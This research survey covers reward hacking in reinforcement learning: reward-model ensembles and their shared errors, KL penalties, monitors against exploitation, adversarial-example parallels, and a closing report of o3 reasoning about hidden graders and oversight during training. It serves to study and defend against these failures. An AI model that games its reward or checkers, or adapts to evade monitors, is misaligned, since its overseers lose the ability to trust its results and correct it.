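An answer with a small advantage and unusual features has a small radius. Training multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j, where Δ_j is the answer's radius and ε is the size of error to guard against. If two answers both have an advantage of 0.6 but lie at distances of 3 and 12 from the average features, their radii are 0.2 and 0.05. At ε = 0.1, training halves the first answer's advantage and multiplies the second's by −1, which makes the second answer less likely instead of more likely.

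In effect, this tests the decision against an infinite ensemble of reward models that differ only in their last layer, with almost no extra computation. On Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter policy, a larger gold model rated the policy's summaries above human-written ones 60% of the time, compared with 21% for the unmodified algorithm and 16% before training. A real ensemble of three smaller reward models, with a penalty for disagreement, reached 6%. The advantage was smaller in most other experiments. With one 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the unmodified algorithm did about as well (67% against 66%) and another method did better (78%). Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings using the gold scores, which developers do not have in practice.

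The radius is a mathematical guarantee that covers small changes to the reward model, whereas the certificate in randomized smoothing covers every small change an attacker could make to an image. The radius does not establish whether the original score was right. If the features lead every last layer near the current one to overrate an answer, the radius is large and training proceeds at nearly full strength. With a very weak KL penalty, quality collapsed with or without the new method.

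The same distinction between accuracy and robustness appears in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), which studied monitors that penalize a policy for exploiting flaws in its reward. A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training. Simulated monitors that made random mistakes, which a policy cannot learn to trigger, matched or outperformed real monitors of similar or higher accuracy. Monitors trained on examples from earlier runs suppressed exploitation well, although policies in new runs still partly adapted to them. No intervention fully stopped exploitation without reducing performance somewhat.

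### Can feedback patch the flaws in time?

An exchange in 2023 addressed whether a reward model needs to be robust at all. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a post for the research organization FAR AI, Gleave argued that many plans for aligning AI depend on a helper model that trains or checks the main one. When the helper supplies the reward, training encourages the main model to exploit it. Image classifiers had remained vulnerable after nearly a decade of intense work, and language models and even a Go program that played better than any human were vulnerable too. Gleave expected reward models to stay exploitable as well, and favored designs that still work when the helper has flaws.

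A critic replied in the comments that standard training with human feedback only needs a reward model that is right about the outputs the policy currently produces, not about every possible output. If the policy starts to exploit a flaw, the bad answers appear in the next batch that people label, and the updated reward model stops rewarding them. The updated model may have other flaws, but the policy has to find those first, and each update makes a little more optimization safe. On this view, a fragile reward model mainly means that developers need more labels, and larger models seem to need fewer labels over time.

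Gleave accepted much of this but thought that whether the approach works could depend on how many labels it needs. Suppose a reward model's flaws come from combinations of 20 features of style. If each correction teaches it to ignore one feature, 20 corrections are enough. If each correction fixes only the exact combination that people saw, about a million corrections could be needed, and developers might as well have people score the policy directly. Gleave also expected training to need more labels once it has to teach new abilities instead of bringing out those a model already has.

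They also disagreed about how much harm a briefly exploited reward model does. The critic saw it as a benign failure that wastes some training and shows up early, so companies have every reason to fix it. Gleave worried that rewarding bad behavior even for a while could give the policy a tendency that later corrections would teach it to hide.

The critic is therefore right only if people recognize the bad answers, their labels arrive before the policy has changed much, each label corrects more than the answer it was given for, and no single answer does serious harm before the correction. Gleave is right only if policies find new flaws faster than people can label them. For the result to be dangerous and not just expensive, the policy must also retain some of what it learned from the flaws after the correction.

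Later experiments support parts of both positions. At most two rounds and a few thousand examples were enough to stop Adv-RM's attack, and ordinary training found far fewer flaws than a policy built to look for them, which both favor the critic. But when Lyu and colleagues blocked the first pattern that a policy exploited, the policy soon exploited another, and people would have had to label the new answers very quickly to keep up. Results from image classifiers also support Gleave's pessimism, since even with 300 million extra images, a quarter of the test pictures were still open to attack. However, robust accuracy counts a picture as a failure if even one nearby version fools the classifier, while the critic's argument only requires the reward model to be right about what the policy actually writes.

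Gleave proposed a procedure that could help to settle the matter. Developers would train a policy against the current reward model, have people label its answers and update the reward model. They would then return the policy to its earlier state and train it again, repeating the cycle until people approved of the result. The final policy would never have learned from the flaws that people caught. The procedure would use more labels than ordinary training, and the number of extra labels would measure the burden of having a fragile reward model. If that number stayed low as policies became more capable, the critic's view would look right. If it grew quickly, developers would need either more robust reward models or training methods that depend less on reward models.

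## Why members of an ensemble fail together

The ensembles in earlier sections often reduced exploitation but rarely prevented it, because all their members made some of the same errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* gives a mathematical model that predicts how much an ensemble helps when its members share part of their errors. It also shows why we cannot determine the size of that shared part from the members' scores alone.

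### Shared and individual errors

In this model, a member's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus an error. In the simplest version, member j's error has two parts:

e_j = c + u_j

The shared error c is the same for every member, and the individual error u_j is specific to member j. Both vary from answer to answer, average zero and are independent of each other. For example, overrating long answers is part of c if all the reward models do it, and overrating exclamation marks is part of u_j if only member j does. The shared error plays much the same role as plausibility in Zhou's proof about voting rules.

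Let σ² be the variance of each member's error and ρ the correlation between any two members' errors. Two members have only c in common, so c has variance ρσ² and each u_j has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging J members leaves c unchanged and divides the variance of the individual part by J. The variance of the mean error is therefore

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/J = σ² · ( 1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J )

With independent errors, it would be σ²/J. The ensemble is therefore worth only

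J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent members. At ρ = 0.3, five members are worth 2.3 independent ones, and no number of members is worth more than 1/ρ, or 3.3.

### How search finds the remaining error

A low variance means that the ensemble is close to right on most answers, but best-of-n sampling looks for an unusual one. Suppose a policy writes K answers and the ensemble picks the one with the highest mean score. The overstatement is the amount by which that score exceeds the answer's quality. On average, it is at most

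√( 2v · log K )

This bound assumes that the mean error z is sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. Formally, the average of exp(λz) must be at most exp(λ²v/2) for every λ. If the errors are normal, v is the variance calculated above.

The proof is short. The overstatement cannot exceed the largest of the K mean errors. For any positive λ, exp(λ · max z) is at most the sum of the K values of exp(λz), and it follows that

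average of max z ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 log K / v), where it equals the bound. The K answers don't have to be independent.

The table applies the bound with σ = 1. The last column gives the number of samples at which each ensemble's bound reaches that of a single judge at K = 100.

| Ensemble | v | Bound at K = 100 | Samples to reach 3.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
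| One judge | 1.00 | 3.03 | 100 |
| Five judges, ρ = 0.3 | 0.44 | 2.01 | about 35,000 |
| Infinitely many judges, ρ = 0.3 | 0.30 | 1.66 | about 4.6 million |
| Five independent judges | 0.20 | 1.36 | 10 billion |

Five correlated judges allow far more search before the bound reaches the single judge's level. Best-of-n can go to a KL divergence of about 9.5 nats instead of 3.6. But adding more judges with the same correlation cannot bring the bound at K = 100 below 1.66, which is 55% of the single judge's.

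The actual overstatement is usually smaller than the bound. The largest of 100 independent standard normal errors averages about 2.5, compared with a bound of 3.03, and the winning answer often wins partly on quality. In the paper's simulations of 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and K, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound.

Scores can overstate quality without quality falling. With normal errors that are independent of quality, the model explains the overstatement but not the declines in quality that Gao and colleagues measured.

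### Why disagreement cannot reveal a shared error

Suppose five reward models all give long answers an extra point. Long answers may really be a point better, or all five models may be wrong. The scores are the same either way. More generally, take any function h of the answer, add it to the quality q and subtract it from every member's error:

(q + h) + (e_j − h) = q + e_j

No score changes, so no statistic calculated from the scores can distinguish the two cases. Disagreement is one such statistic. If it is the average squared distance between the members' scores and their mean, its expected value is

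σ² · (1 − ρ) · (J − 1)/J

For five judges with σ = 1, the expected variance of their scores around the ensemble mean is 0.56 when their errors have correlation ρ = 0.3 and 0.08 when ρ = 0.9. The ensemble with mostly shared errors looks more trustworthy because its judges agree more, although its mean is less reliable.

Disagreement can still show where individual members are unreliable. A small experiment tested whether disagreement is also useful for choosing training prompts. Policies trained on prompts that the judges disagreed about scored 0.023 higher with an outside judge than policies trained on random prompts. With only three pairs of runs, the 95% interval was −0.023 to 0.069, which is too wide to tell whether choosing prompts this way helps.

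Contradictions can sometimes reveal shared errors without labels. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave models pairs of claims such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". Exactly one must be true, so two models that accept both have made the same mistake. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this test caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because without labels this can't be distinguished from both models being right. A judge that rarely contradicts itself can therefore pass the test and still share many errors with others.

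### Measuring errors from outside

To find the rest of the shared error, developers need information from outside the ensemble, such as human ratings or a program that checks answers. One outside measure is not enough if it makes errors. When developers subtract its rating from each member's score, its error enters every difference and looks like an error that all the members share. If its error is independent of theirs and has variance τ², the estimated variance of the members' mean error is too high by τ².

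Developers can solve this by calculating the members' errors against each of two outside measures, then taking the covariance between the two sets of results. If the two measures' errors are independent of each other and of the members' errors, the measures' errors cancel out on average and leave the members' true covariance. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, one noisy measure gave estimates of up to 1.626, while two gave 0.621 to 0.623.

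Independence is hard to achieve. If both outside measures overrate long answers as the ensemble does, the subtraction removes that error and the ensemble looks sound. A program that checks answers and a separate reward model are a better pair than two similar reward models. In one test, two outside reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on math answers but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where no program could determine which model was right.

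*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* also reports that four real reward models from three families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. Compared with a single reward model, the ensemble reduced overstatement at K = 32 by 33% for one small policy and 46% for another. The quality lost by not picking the best available answer fell by only 10% and 16%, respectively. These figures rely on one outside reward model, whose own errors may have made the ensemble look more correlated than it was.

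A second test used math problems with known answers and all 31 combinations of five reward models. The mean of all five picked a correct answer on 10% of the test problems, about three percentage points more than single models did on average. About 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32 samples, so the ensemble missed most of the problems it could have gotten right. No other aggregation rule was detectably better than the mean, though small differences are hard to detect when the policy produces so few correct answers. The researchers also calculated a guarantee that does not assume normal errors, but it was too loose to be useful with 80 pairs of answers, and they estimated that a useful one would need about 100,000.

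### Correlated mistakes across language models

Models from different companies also share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers on two multiple-choice leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after accounting for shared company and architecture.

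Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models using a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. If they match on 91%, they are halfway from the expected 82% to 100%, and a simple version of the measure gives 0.5. The full version also considers which wrong answers the models favor and how confident they are. Similarity increased with accuracy even between different developers' models, and question difficulty explained little of the increase. Models acting as judges also gave higher grades to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy.

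Newer models show the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked judges which of two responses was better. The table gives results for 400 pairs.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
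| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The frontier models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the small open models, so combining the two groups doubled the effective number. But the vote of the three strongest judges was more accurate than the vote of all eleven. A high effective number means that averaging removes more of the members' error, but much error can remain. On a second dataset, where the frontier models were much less accurate, all eleven together did best.

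Some of these correlations may come from mistakes in the answer key, since all the judges are scored against the same one. If 3% of the labels are wrong and two judges each misjudge 5% of the pairs independently, their measured errors would correlate at 0.33 even though their real errors are independent. This effect is largest for accurate judges, because wrong labels account for a larger share of their apparent errors. It could therefore explain part of the 0.56 correlation between the three strongest judges, and part of the trend for better models to make more similar mistakes.

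Labeling mistakes probably do not explain all of the correlation between models' errors. Gorbett and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.28 on simple factual statements with almost no labeling mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.65 between the errors of 15 models making rough numerical estimates. Removing questions with suspicious answer keys changed the models' average errors by only about 5%. Averaging the 15 models did not reduce their bias, whereas independent biases would have shrunk by a factor of 3.9.

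*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher correlation of 0.77 between forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier work. But the comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the human figures come from different questions and a surprising event makes every reasonable forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Choosing judges from different developers helps less than one might hope. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* came from seven families, but their average error correlation was 0.39. By the formula above, adding more judges like them could never give more than 2.6 effective votes. Gorbett and colleagues show why reducing correlation can also have little effect. If two judges accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, both accept the same false claim at a rate of

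p₁p₂ + ρ · √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )

When both rates are 20%, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint acceptance from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering both rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. Gorbett and colleagues found average correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them when they used simple classifiers to extract verdicts from the models' internal activations. With one type of classifier, joint acceptance in their data was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another, it was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them.

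### Why separately trained models share flaws

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that pictures contain patterns that help predict the correct label but can be reversed by a tiny change to the picture. People don't notice these patterns, but image classifiers use them because training rewards accuracy. Two networks trained on similar pictures are likely to learn the same patterns, so one altered picture can fool both.

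Ilyas and colleagues tested this with a training set that looks mislabeled to a person. They might alter a picture of a dog slightly until a network classified it as a cat, and then label it "cat". They did this across the training set and trained a new network on the result. The new network classified unaltered test pictures with good accuracy, so the alterations must have contained information useful for recognizing real cats. They acknowledged that this does not explain every adversarial example, since another researcher had constructed some that do not use such patterns.

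*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) proposes that adversarial examples can arise because networks often represent more features than they have dimensions. The features then overlap, so changing one also affects others, and an attack can combine many of these side effects to change the result. Networks tend to arrange features that often occur together so that they interfere less, and strong correlations in the data can force separately trained networks into nearly the same arrangement. In small artificial networks, attacks on one network also worked on another 5% of the time when the inputs were uncorrelated, 33% when they were correlated in pairs and 98% when correlations linked all the classes. In networks with enough dimensions for every class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Larger image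 classifiers also developed similar patterns of overlap in separate training runs, but the transfer rates come only from the artificial networks. The paper does not claim that overlap is the only cause.

Members that work differently inside can also share flaws. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) considers two networks that compute the same function through different internal representations. Any input that fools one also fools the other, but a change made directly to one network's representation would probably not work in the other. A policy can affect reward models only through the text it writes, so internal differences between them help only if they lead to different scores.

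Shared pretraining is another likely cause. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that shared pretraining was strongly associated with transfer, which fits Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that reward models from different pretraining runs made better ensembles. Transfer also depended on the pair of detectors and the type of attack. A low transfer rate may therefore mean only that the two detectors are a poor match, which probably explains some of the low rates in the 2017 transfer table.

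For reward models, length could be the kind of pattern Ilyas and colleagues described, since it helped to predict people's choices in Eisenstein and colleagues' data. The rise in lists is harder to explain this way, because the preference data did not favor them. Some reward models may have acquired a preference for lists in pretraining, or lists may have been correlated with something else that people liked. Nobody has shown which cause produces most of the shared errors in reward models. To find out, researchers could vary the pretraining data, the preference labels and the architecture separately and measure the errors on answers from optimized policies.

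### Where the model stops applying

The average correlation between pairs of members' errors doesn't determine how often all the members fail together. For example, three judges might have four equally likely outcomes. In one, none of them is wrong, and in each of the other three, a different pair is wrong and the third judge is right. Each judge is then wrong half the time and any two judges have uncorrelated errors, but the three are never all wrong together. If every verdict were reversed, each judge would still be wrong half the time and every correlation would still be zero, but all three would be wrong together a quarter of the time.

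Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 math problems, or 5.2%. A Gaussian model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. Seventeen problems are few, but the 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1% lies above the prediction. No vote among these models' answers could have solved those problems. For a jury that requires unanimity, what matters is how often all members fail together, and developers have to measure that rate directly rather than infer it from pairwise correlations.

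The best-of-K bound also fails when extreme errors are too common. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t falls only as 1/t³. As K rises from 100 to 35,000, the largest error among K answers grows roughly with the cube root of K, from about 5 to about 33, while the single-judge bound rises only from 3.03 to 4.57. In this case, the minimum has a clearer advantage over the mean, because when one of five members makes a large overestimate, a fifth of it remains in the mean.

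Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that heavy-tailed errors can also defeat a KL penalty. Some policies can then earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. With light-tailed errors, the best policy in their model becomes more useful as the penalty weakens. The reward models they measured appeared to have light tails, but they warned that future sources of reward might not.

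When search adapts to earlier scores, the bound still holds if the next answer's mean error averages zero and stays sub-Gaussian with the same v, whatever has happened so far. Training can break this condition because it makes the policy write more answers like those that scored well, including those that scored well by mistake. If training raises the average error from 0 to 1, scores are one point too high on average even before selection. The correlations between errors, which developers usually measure on the original policy's answers, can change too. To keep using the bound, developers would have to remeasure the errors on new answers as the policy changes.

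## Where training a policy differs from attacking a classifier

Members of an ensemble share errors, but a policy has to find them before it can exploit them. Attackers who optimized against all the members of an image ensemble nearly always found shared errors, while policies in training only sometimes did. Five differences between the two kinds of search help explain this, and some make the reward designer's job harder.

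### Scores instead of gradients

An attacker with full access to a classifier can use its gradients, while a policy trained with PPO or GRPO gets only scores from the reward model. That slows the search, but experience with attacks on image classifiers suggests that hiding the gradients gives little protection by itself.

Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested nine image defenses, including ADP and error-correcting codes, against attackers who could not see the weights. In the adaptive version, the attacker had some of the training images, labeled them with the defended classifier, and trained a substitute network on the labels. The attacker then built adversarial examples against the substitute and tried them on the defense. Seven of the nine defenses improved on an undefended network by less than 25%. These attackers needed only the classifier's final decisions,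 not numerical scores. But the comparison with training is loose, because a policy has no substitute network to attack.

Some developers do give the model they are training the reward model's gradients. This is difficult with text, which consists of separate tokens, but easy with images, where a small change to a pixel changes the score smoothly. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, studied image generators trained this way and described reward hacking in them as a form of adversarial attack. They measured how far an attacker could lower the reward r with a small change ε to a generated image x:

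sharpness = average of [ r(x) − min over ‖ε‖ < ρ of r(x + ε) ]

As Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained, higher sharpness was associated with lower scores from two other reward models, which stood in for human preference (correlations of −0.80 and −0.67). Sharpness and the scores may both have drifted as training went on, so the correlations do not show that sharpness caused the decline.

Kim and Sim's remedy was to train on the lowest reward among slightly altered versions of the image or of the generator's weights. For altered images, this is the minimum rule applied to an ensemble whose members are the same reward model applied to different copies. Training on the ordinary reward raised the training score but lowered other scores and visible quality, while the new reward raised all the scores. But the method should do little about a broad preference, such as one for vivid colors, because every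 slightly altered copy of a vivid image is also vivid.

Image generators trained from scores alone also exploit their rewards. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained a generator with a human-preference reward, with an object-detector reward, and with both together. The preference reward led to oversaturated colors, and the detector reward led to simple, less realistic scenes. Combining them made training more stable but did not remove these biases. Under every reward, the generator also produced duplicated limbs and merged objects, such as a human body with a bear's head.

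To find out why, Hong and colleagues showed eight existing reward models 202 pairs of images in which only one image had such a fault. The models preferred the sound image 39% to 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A new reward model, built from about 200 example images to detect these faults, preferred it 80% of the time. Adding this model to the combined reward raised a benchmark's realism score from 0.48 to 0.58, but the aesthetic score fell from 0.60 to 0.52. The addition improved realism more than combining two reward models that could not detect the shared fault.

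Hong and colleagues mention an earlier hypothesis that gradient training is more prone to exploitation. Neither study trained one generator both ways against the same reward, so the size of the effect is unknown. Withholding gradients probably helps the designer somewhat, mainly by making the search less efficient.

### A distortion limit and a KL penalty

An attacker on CIFAR-10 usually has to keep every pixel value within 8 brightness levels of the original. A policy can write anything, and a KL penalty only discourages it from moving far from the starting distribution. The penalty is an average over all answers, so it limits rare behavior weakly. If the starting policy writes a certain kind of answer once in a million times and training raises that to 1%, this change alone adds less than 0.1 nats to the KL divergence.

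Whether the penalty is enough depends on how common very large errors are. Kwa and colleagues showed this by constructing a policy that moves just enough probability to answers the reward overrates by more than t. If such answers make up a share c/t of the policy's output, they raise the average reward by roughly c or more. The KL cost is about

(c/t) · log( (c/t) / Pr(error > t) )

where Pr(error > t) is the share of such answers under the starting policy. The table gives the cost of raising the reward by at least about 10 points.

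| Size of error exploited (t) | Cost if Pr(error > t) = 1/t³ | Cost if Pr(error > t) = e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2 nats | 9.8 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.16 nats | 10 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

With heavy-tailed errors (middle column), the policy can get the same reward with almost no penalty by exploiting rarer and larger errors. Exploiting larger errors doesn't reduce the penalty when the errors are light-tailed (right column).

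Real reward models seem closer to the second case. Kwa and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model of the same size, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. They then attacked the reward model with a search that used gradients to choose which tokens to replace. The best text it found scored about 2.6 points above average, but its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. A policy that wrote this text 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of average reward, and its KL divergence from the Llama model would be 13.35 nats. With the same KL divergence, best-of-n could choose among about 1.7 million ordinary answers.

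This is an advantage over image classification, where the attacker isn't penalized for a strange input within the distortion limit. But it depends on the weight of the penalty, β. The attack text must score at least 1,340β above the average answer before the ideal policy would favor it. That is 134 points at β = 0.1, but only 1.3 points at β = 0.001, the weight DeepSeek used for R1. On this reward model's scale, the weaker penalty alone would no longer rule the text out.

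Light-tailed errors do not guarantee good results either. Kwa and colleagues proved that quality keeps rising as the penalty weakens if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, but Gao and colleagues had seen quality fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in real reward models depend on quality. They give an example in which quality is normally distributed with variance 1. Errors have variance 4 for mediocre answers (quality between −1 and 1) and are zero for all others. The errors average zero at every level of quality, yet nearly all of the highest scores go to mediocre answers with large positive errors, so harder selection cannot push average quality above the mediocre range.

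Because the region is larger, the designer also has no labels for most of what a policy might write, which makes adversarial training harder for reward models than for classifiers.

### One flaw or enough samples

An attack on a classifier can succeed if even one adversarial example exists within the limit, but a policy trained on sampled answers has to write an exploit before the reward can reinforce it. In Kwa and colleagues' experiment, the gradient-based search that found the attack text ran for about eight hours on one GPU, whereas the Llama model would have to write around 10^582 texts before it could be expected to produce that one by chance.

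Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give an equation that helps to explain how quickly a rare exploit spreads. They model GRPO on a single prompt with two kinds of answers, correct and incorrect, and a reward of 0 or 1. The equation works equally well if the kind that earns more reward is an exploit. Let y be its share of all answers, J the difference between the two kinds' acceptance rates, σ the standard deviation of the rewards and η the learning rate. Then

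dy/dt = η · (J/σ) · y²(1 − y)²

While y is small, it grows at a rate proportional to y². If the reward also accepts some ordinary answers, σ stays nearly constant, and the time until the exploit becomes common is roughly inversely proportional to the starting value of y. An exploit that starts at one answer in 10,000 therefore takes about ten times as long as one that starts at one in 1,000, and an exploit that starts at zero never appears. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that policies exploited patterns with higher exposure sooner. J also explains why their predictions improved when they accounted for how often the judge accepted ordinary answers.

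This difference helps the designer, especially one who uses an ensemble, because outputs that fool every member are rarer than outputs that fool one. How much it helps depends on the scale of training. Each of Lyu and colleagues' runs sampled 76,800 answers, so each had about a 7% chance of including an exploit that occurs once in a million answers. A run with 10 million answers would include it about ten times. A policy also needs to find only one of the reward's many flaws. If a thousand different exploits each occur once in a million answers, about one answer in a thousand contains an exploit.

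Gradient training removes much of this protection. The gradient can point toward a higher-scoring image even if the generator has never produced anything like it.

### Real improvement also earns reward

When a classifier already labels a picture correctly, an attacker can succeed only by causing a mistake. But a policy can raise its score by writing better answers, so training on an imperfect reward can still improve it.

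Random errors are the clearest example. In Rad and colleagues' theoretical model, accuracy rises toward 100% as long as the reward accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. Training with a judge that accepts 60% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones would therefore be slow, but it would still improve accuracy. They tested this by adding artificial errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter language model that was learning to write Python programs. Accuracy rose when correct programs had the higher acceptance rate and fell when wrong programs did.

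Systematic errors are more dangerous because the policy can learn to cause them. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived the exact condition under which the reward rises while correctness falls. They assume a fixed automatic checker that accepts all correct answers and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of answers it accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so that correct answers make up p(1 − q) of the total. In their continuous model of training, correctness falls when

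p · dq/dt > (1 − q) · dp/dt

The left side is the policy's loss from a larger share of accepted answers being wrong, and the right side is its gain from more answers being accepted. Suppose acceptance rises from 50% to 60%. If the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 20% to 30%, accepted correct answers still increase from 40% to 42% of all answers. If the wrong share rises to 40% instead, accepted correct answers fall to 36%.

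Moya and colleagues trace the growth of q to two effects. First, accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share, so once they are common, they tend to become more common. Second, training that favors correct programs over rejected ones might also make the policy better at passing the visible tests by any means, which would increase accepted errors even faster than correct programs. But such training can also increase correct programs faster than accepted errors, and if this effect is strong enough, the share of errors shrinks.

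The possibility of real improvement also makes exploitation harder to detect. An attacker knows the true label and can see that the attack has worked, but a developer who sees the reward rise cannot tell how much of the rise is real. Moya and colleagues prove that a complete record of the prompts, answers, rewards and gradients would look the same whether the accepted answers were all correct or partly wrong. Similarly, an error shared by all the reward models in an ensemble cannot be detected from their scores. No correction based only on that training record can therefore guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking correct answers. Checking whether some of the accepted answers are actually correct removes this obstacle. In their language-model experiment, the reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on such checks reversed the trend.

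An experiment by Egashira and colleagues suggests that occasional true rewards work best when a policy can use an exploit and still do good work. They used a perfect checker at some training steps and a flawed one at the rest. Where the flaw had only stalled learning, using the perfect checker every ten steps mostly restored progress. The policy usually kept the exploit but combined it with correct reasoning. Nearly all its answers then passed the flawed checker, so most of the remaining learning signal came from the perfect one. Where the exploit came with bad reasoning, accuracy still collapsed when the perfect checker was used every ten steps, and preventing the collapse required using it every two steps.

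### Exploits that work on more than one prompt

An attacker computes a new change to each image, while a policy uses one set of weights for all prompts, so an exploit that works on a single training question may not work on the next. Most of the mistakes that Yue and Vance's policies memorized did not carry over to new questions.

Zhang found a similar limit in programming, even without a KL penalty. The incomplete tests inflated the main policy's reward by 8.4 percentage points, with no comparable loss on new tasks. An audit confirmed real bugs in about 48% of the rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests, so the incomplete tests often rewarded bad work. But in the largest category of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, which left no obvious shared trick for the policy to learn. Doubling the training length did not increase the share of rewards going to wrong programs.

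The same property hurts the designer when a flaw does apply to many prompts, because the policy can then exploit it on all of them. In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues used a checker that accepted slightly wrong sums. One version accepted errors in both directions, and another accepted errors in only one. The one-directional checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but did more damage, especially to the 7-billion-parameter policy. Egashira and colleagues suggest that it pushed policies toward consistently overestimating or underestimating, which works on every sum.

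This difference does not protect best-of-n sampling, which searches separately for each prompt, as an attacker does for each image. What it finds for one prompt does not have to work on another. However, it can choose only among answers that the policy already produces.

### Does the reward need to withstand every input?

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2024 talk to alignment researchers, Carlini warned against choosing a problem that is a "strict superset" of the adversarial-example problem. That problem remained largely unsolved even though it has a clear goal and attackers can search for failures automatically. Carlini gave the example of a defense from a leading security conference. Its designers' own attack raised the classifier's accuracy from 92% to about 100%. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

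Carlini expected language models to be harder to attack in some ways, because nobody can write down a formula for whether an answer is harmful, and searching over separate tokens is harder than adjusting pixels. When Gleave asked whether text might be easier to defend, Carlini agreed that it might, because text offers far fewer possible inputs than images. Carlini was more concerned about evaluation, because he could tell within two days whether an image defense worked but did not think anyone could do the same for a language model.

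Carlini also defended worst-case testing for people who do not expect an attacker, arguing that if someone trying to make a system fail cannot do it, chance will not do it either. This is a good reason to trust a reward that withstands strong attacks. Failing under attack is weaker evidence against a reward, because the attack may rely on an input that training would never produce or that a KL penalty would keep the policy from writing. If Gleave's critic is correct that a reward only has to be right about what the policy writes, designing one does not require solving the whole adversarial-example problem. But a test with one policy covers only the answers that policy found, and a more capable one might write different answers.

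Turner (2022), in *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, questioned the requirement from another direction by imagining a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could make the child care about her evaluation of how hard the child works, or about working hard. A child who cares about her evaluation has a reason to look for behavior that fools her, so her judgment would have to be right about everything the child could think of. A child who cares about working hard has no such reason, and can have an imperfect idea of hard work without much trouble, because the child uses the idea to make decisions and doesn't search for whatever satisfies it best.

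Turner makes the same argument about an AI that values diamonds. If it can predict the results of its own thinking, it will avoid plans that would make it overestimate how many diamonds it produces, because those plans produce few diamonds. Turner therefore proposes rewarding a model during training when it collects diamonds, in the hope that it comes to value diamonds rather than the reward.

If Turner is right, a policy trained on a reward need not behave like an attacker. However, his argument concerns the policy's goals, and a policy can exploit a reward without having reward as a goal. GRPO reinforces whatever scores above average, including the strings that Lyu and colleagues seeded, whether or not the policy has learned that a judge exists. The argument also depends on training producing the intended value, and an imperfect reward may produce a slightly different one.

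### Policies that reason about their graders

Recent evidence suggests that training can move a model toward Turner's first child. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post for OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3, before any safety training. As training progressed, the model more often reasoned about rewards, hidden tests and oversight that its instructions had not mentioned, and searched for a grader that it assumed was there. The trend also appeared in a setting where reasoning length hardly changed, so longer reasoning did not explain it.

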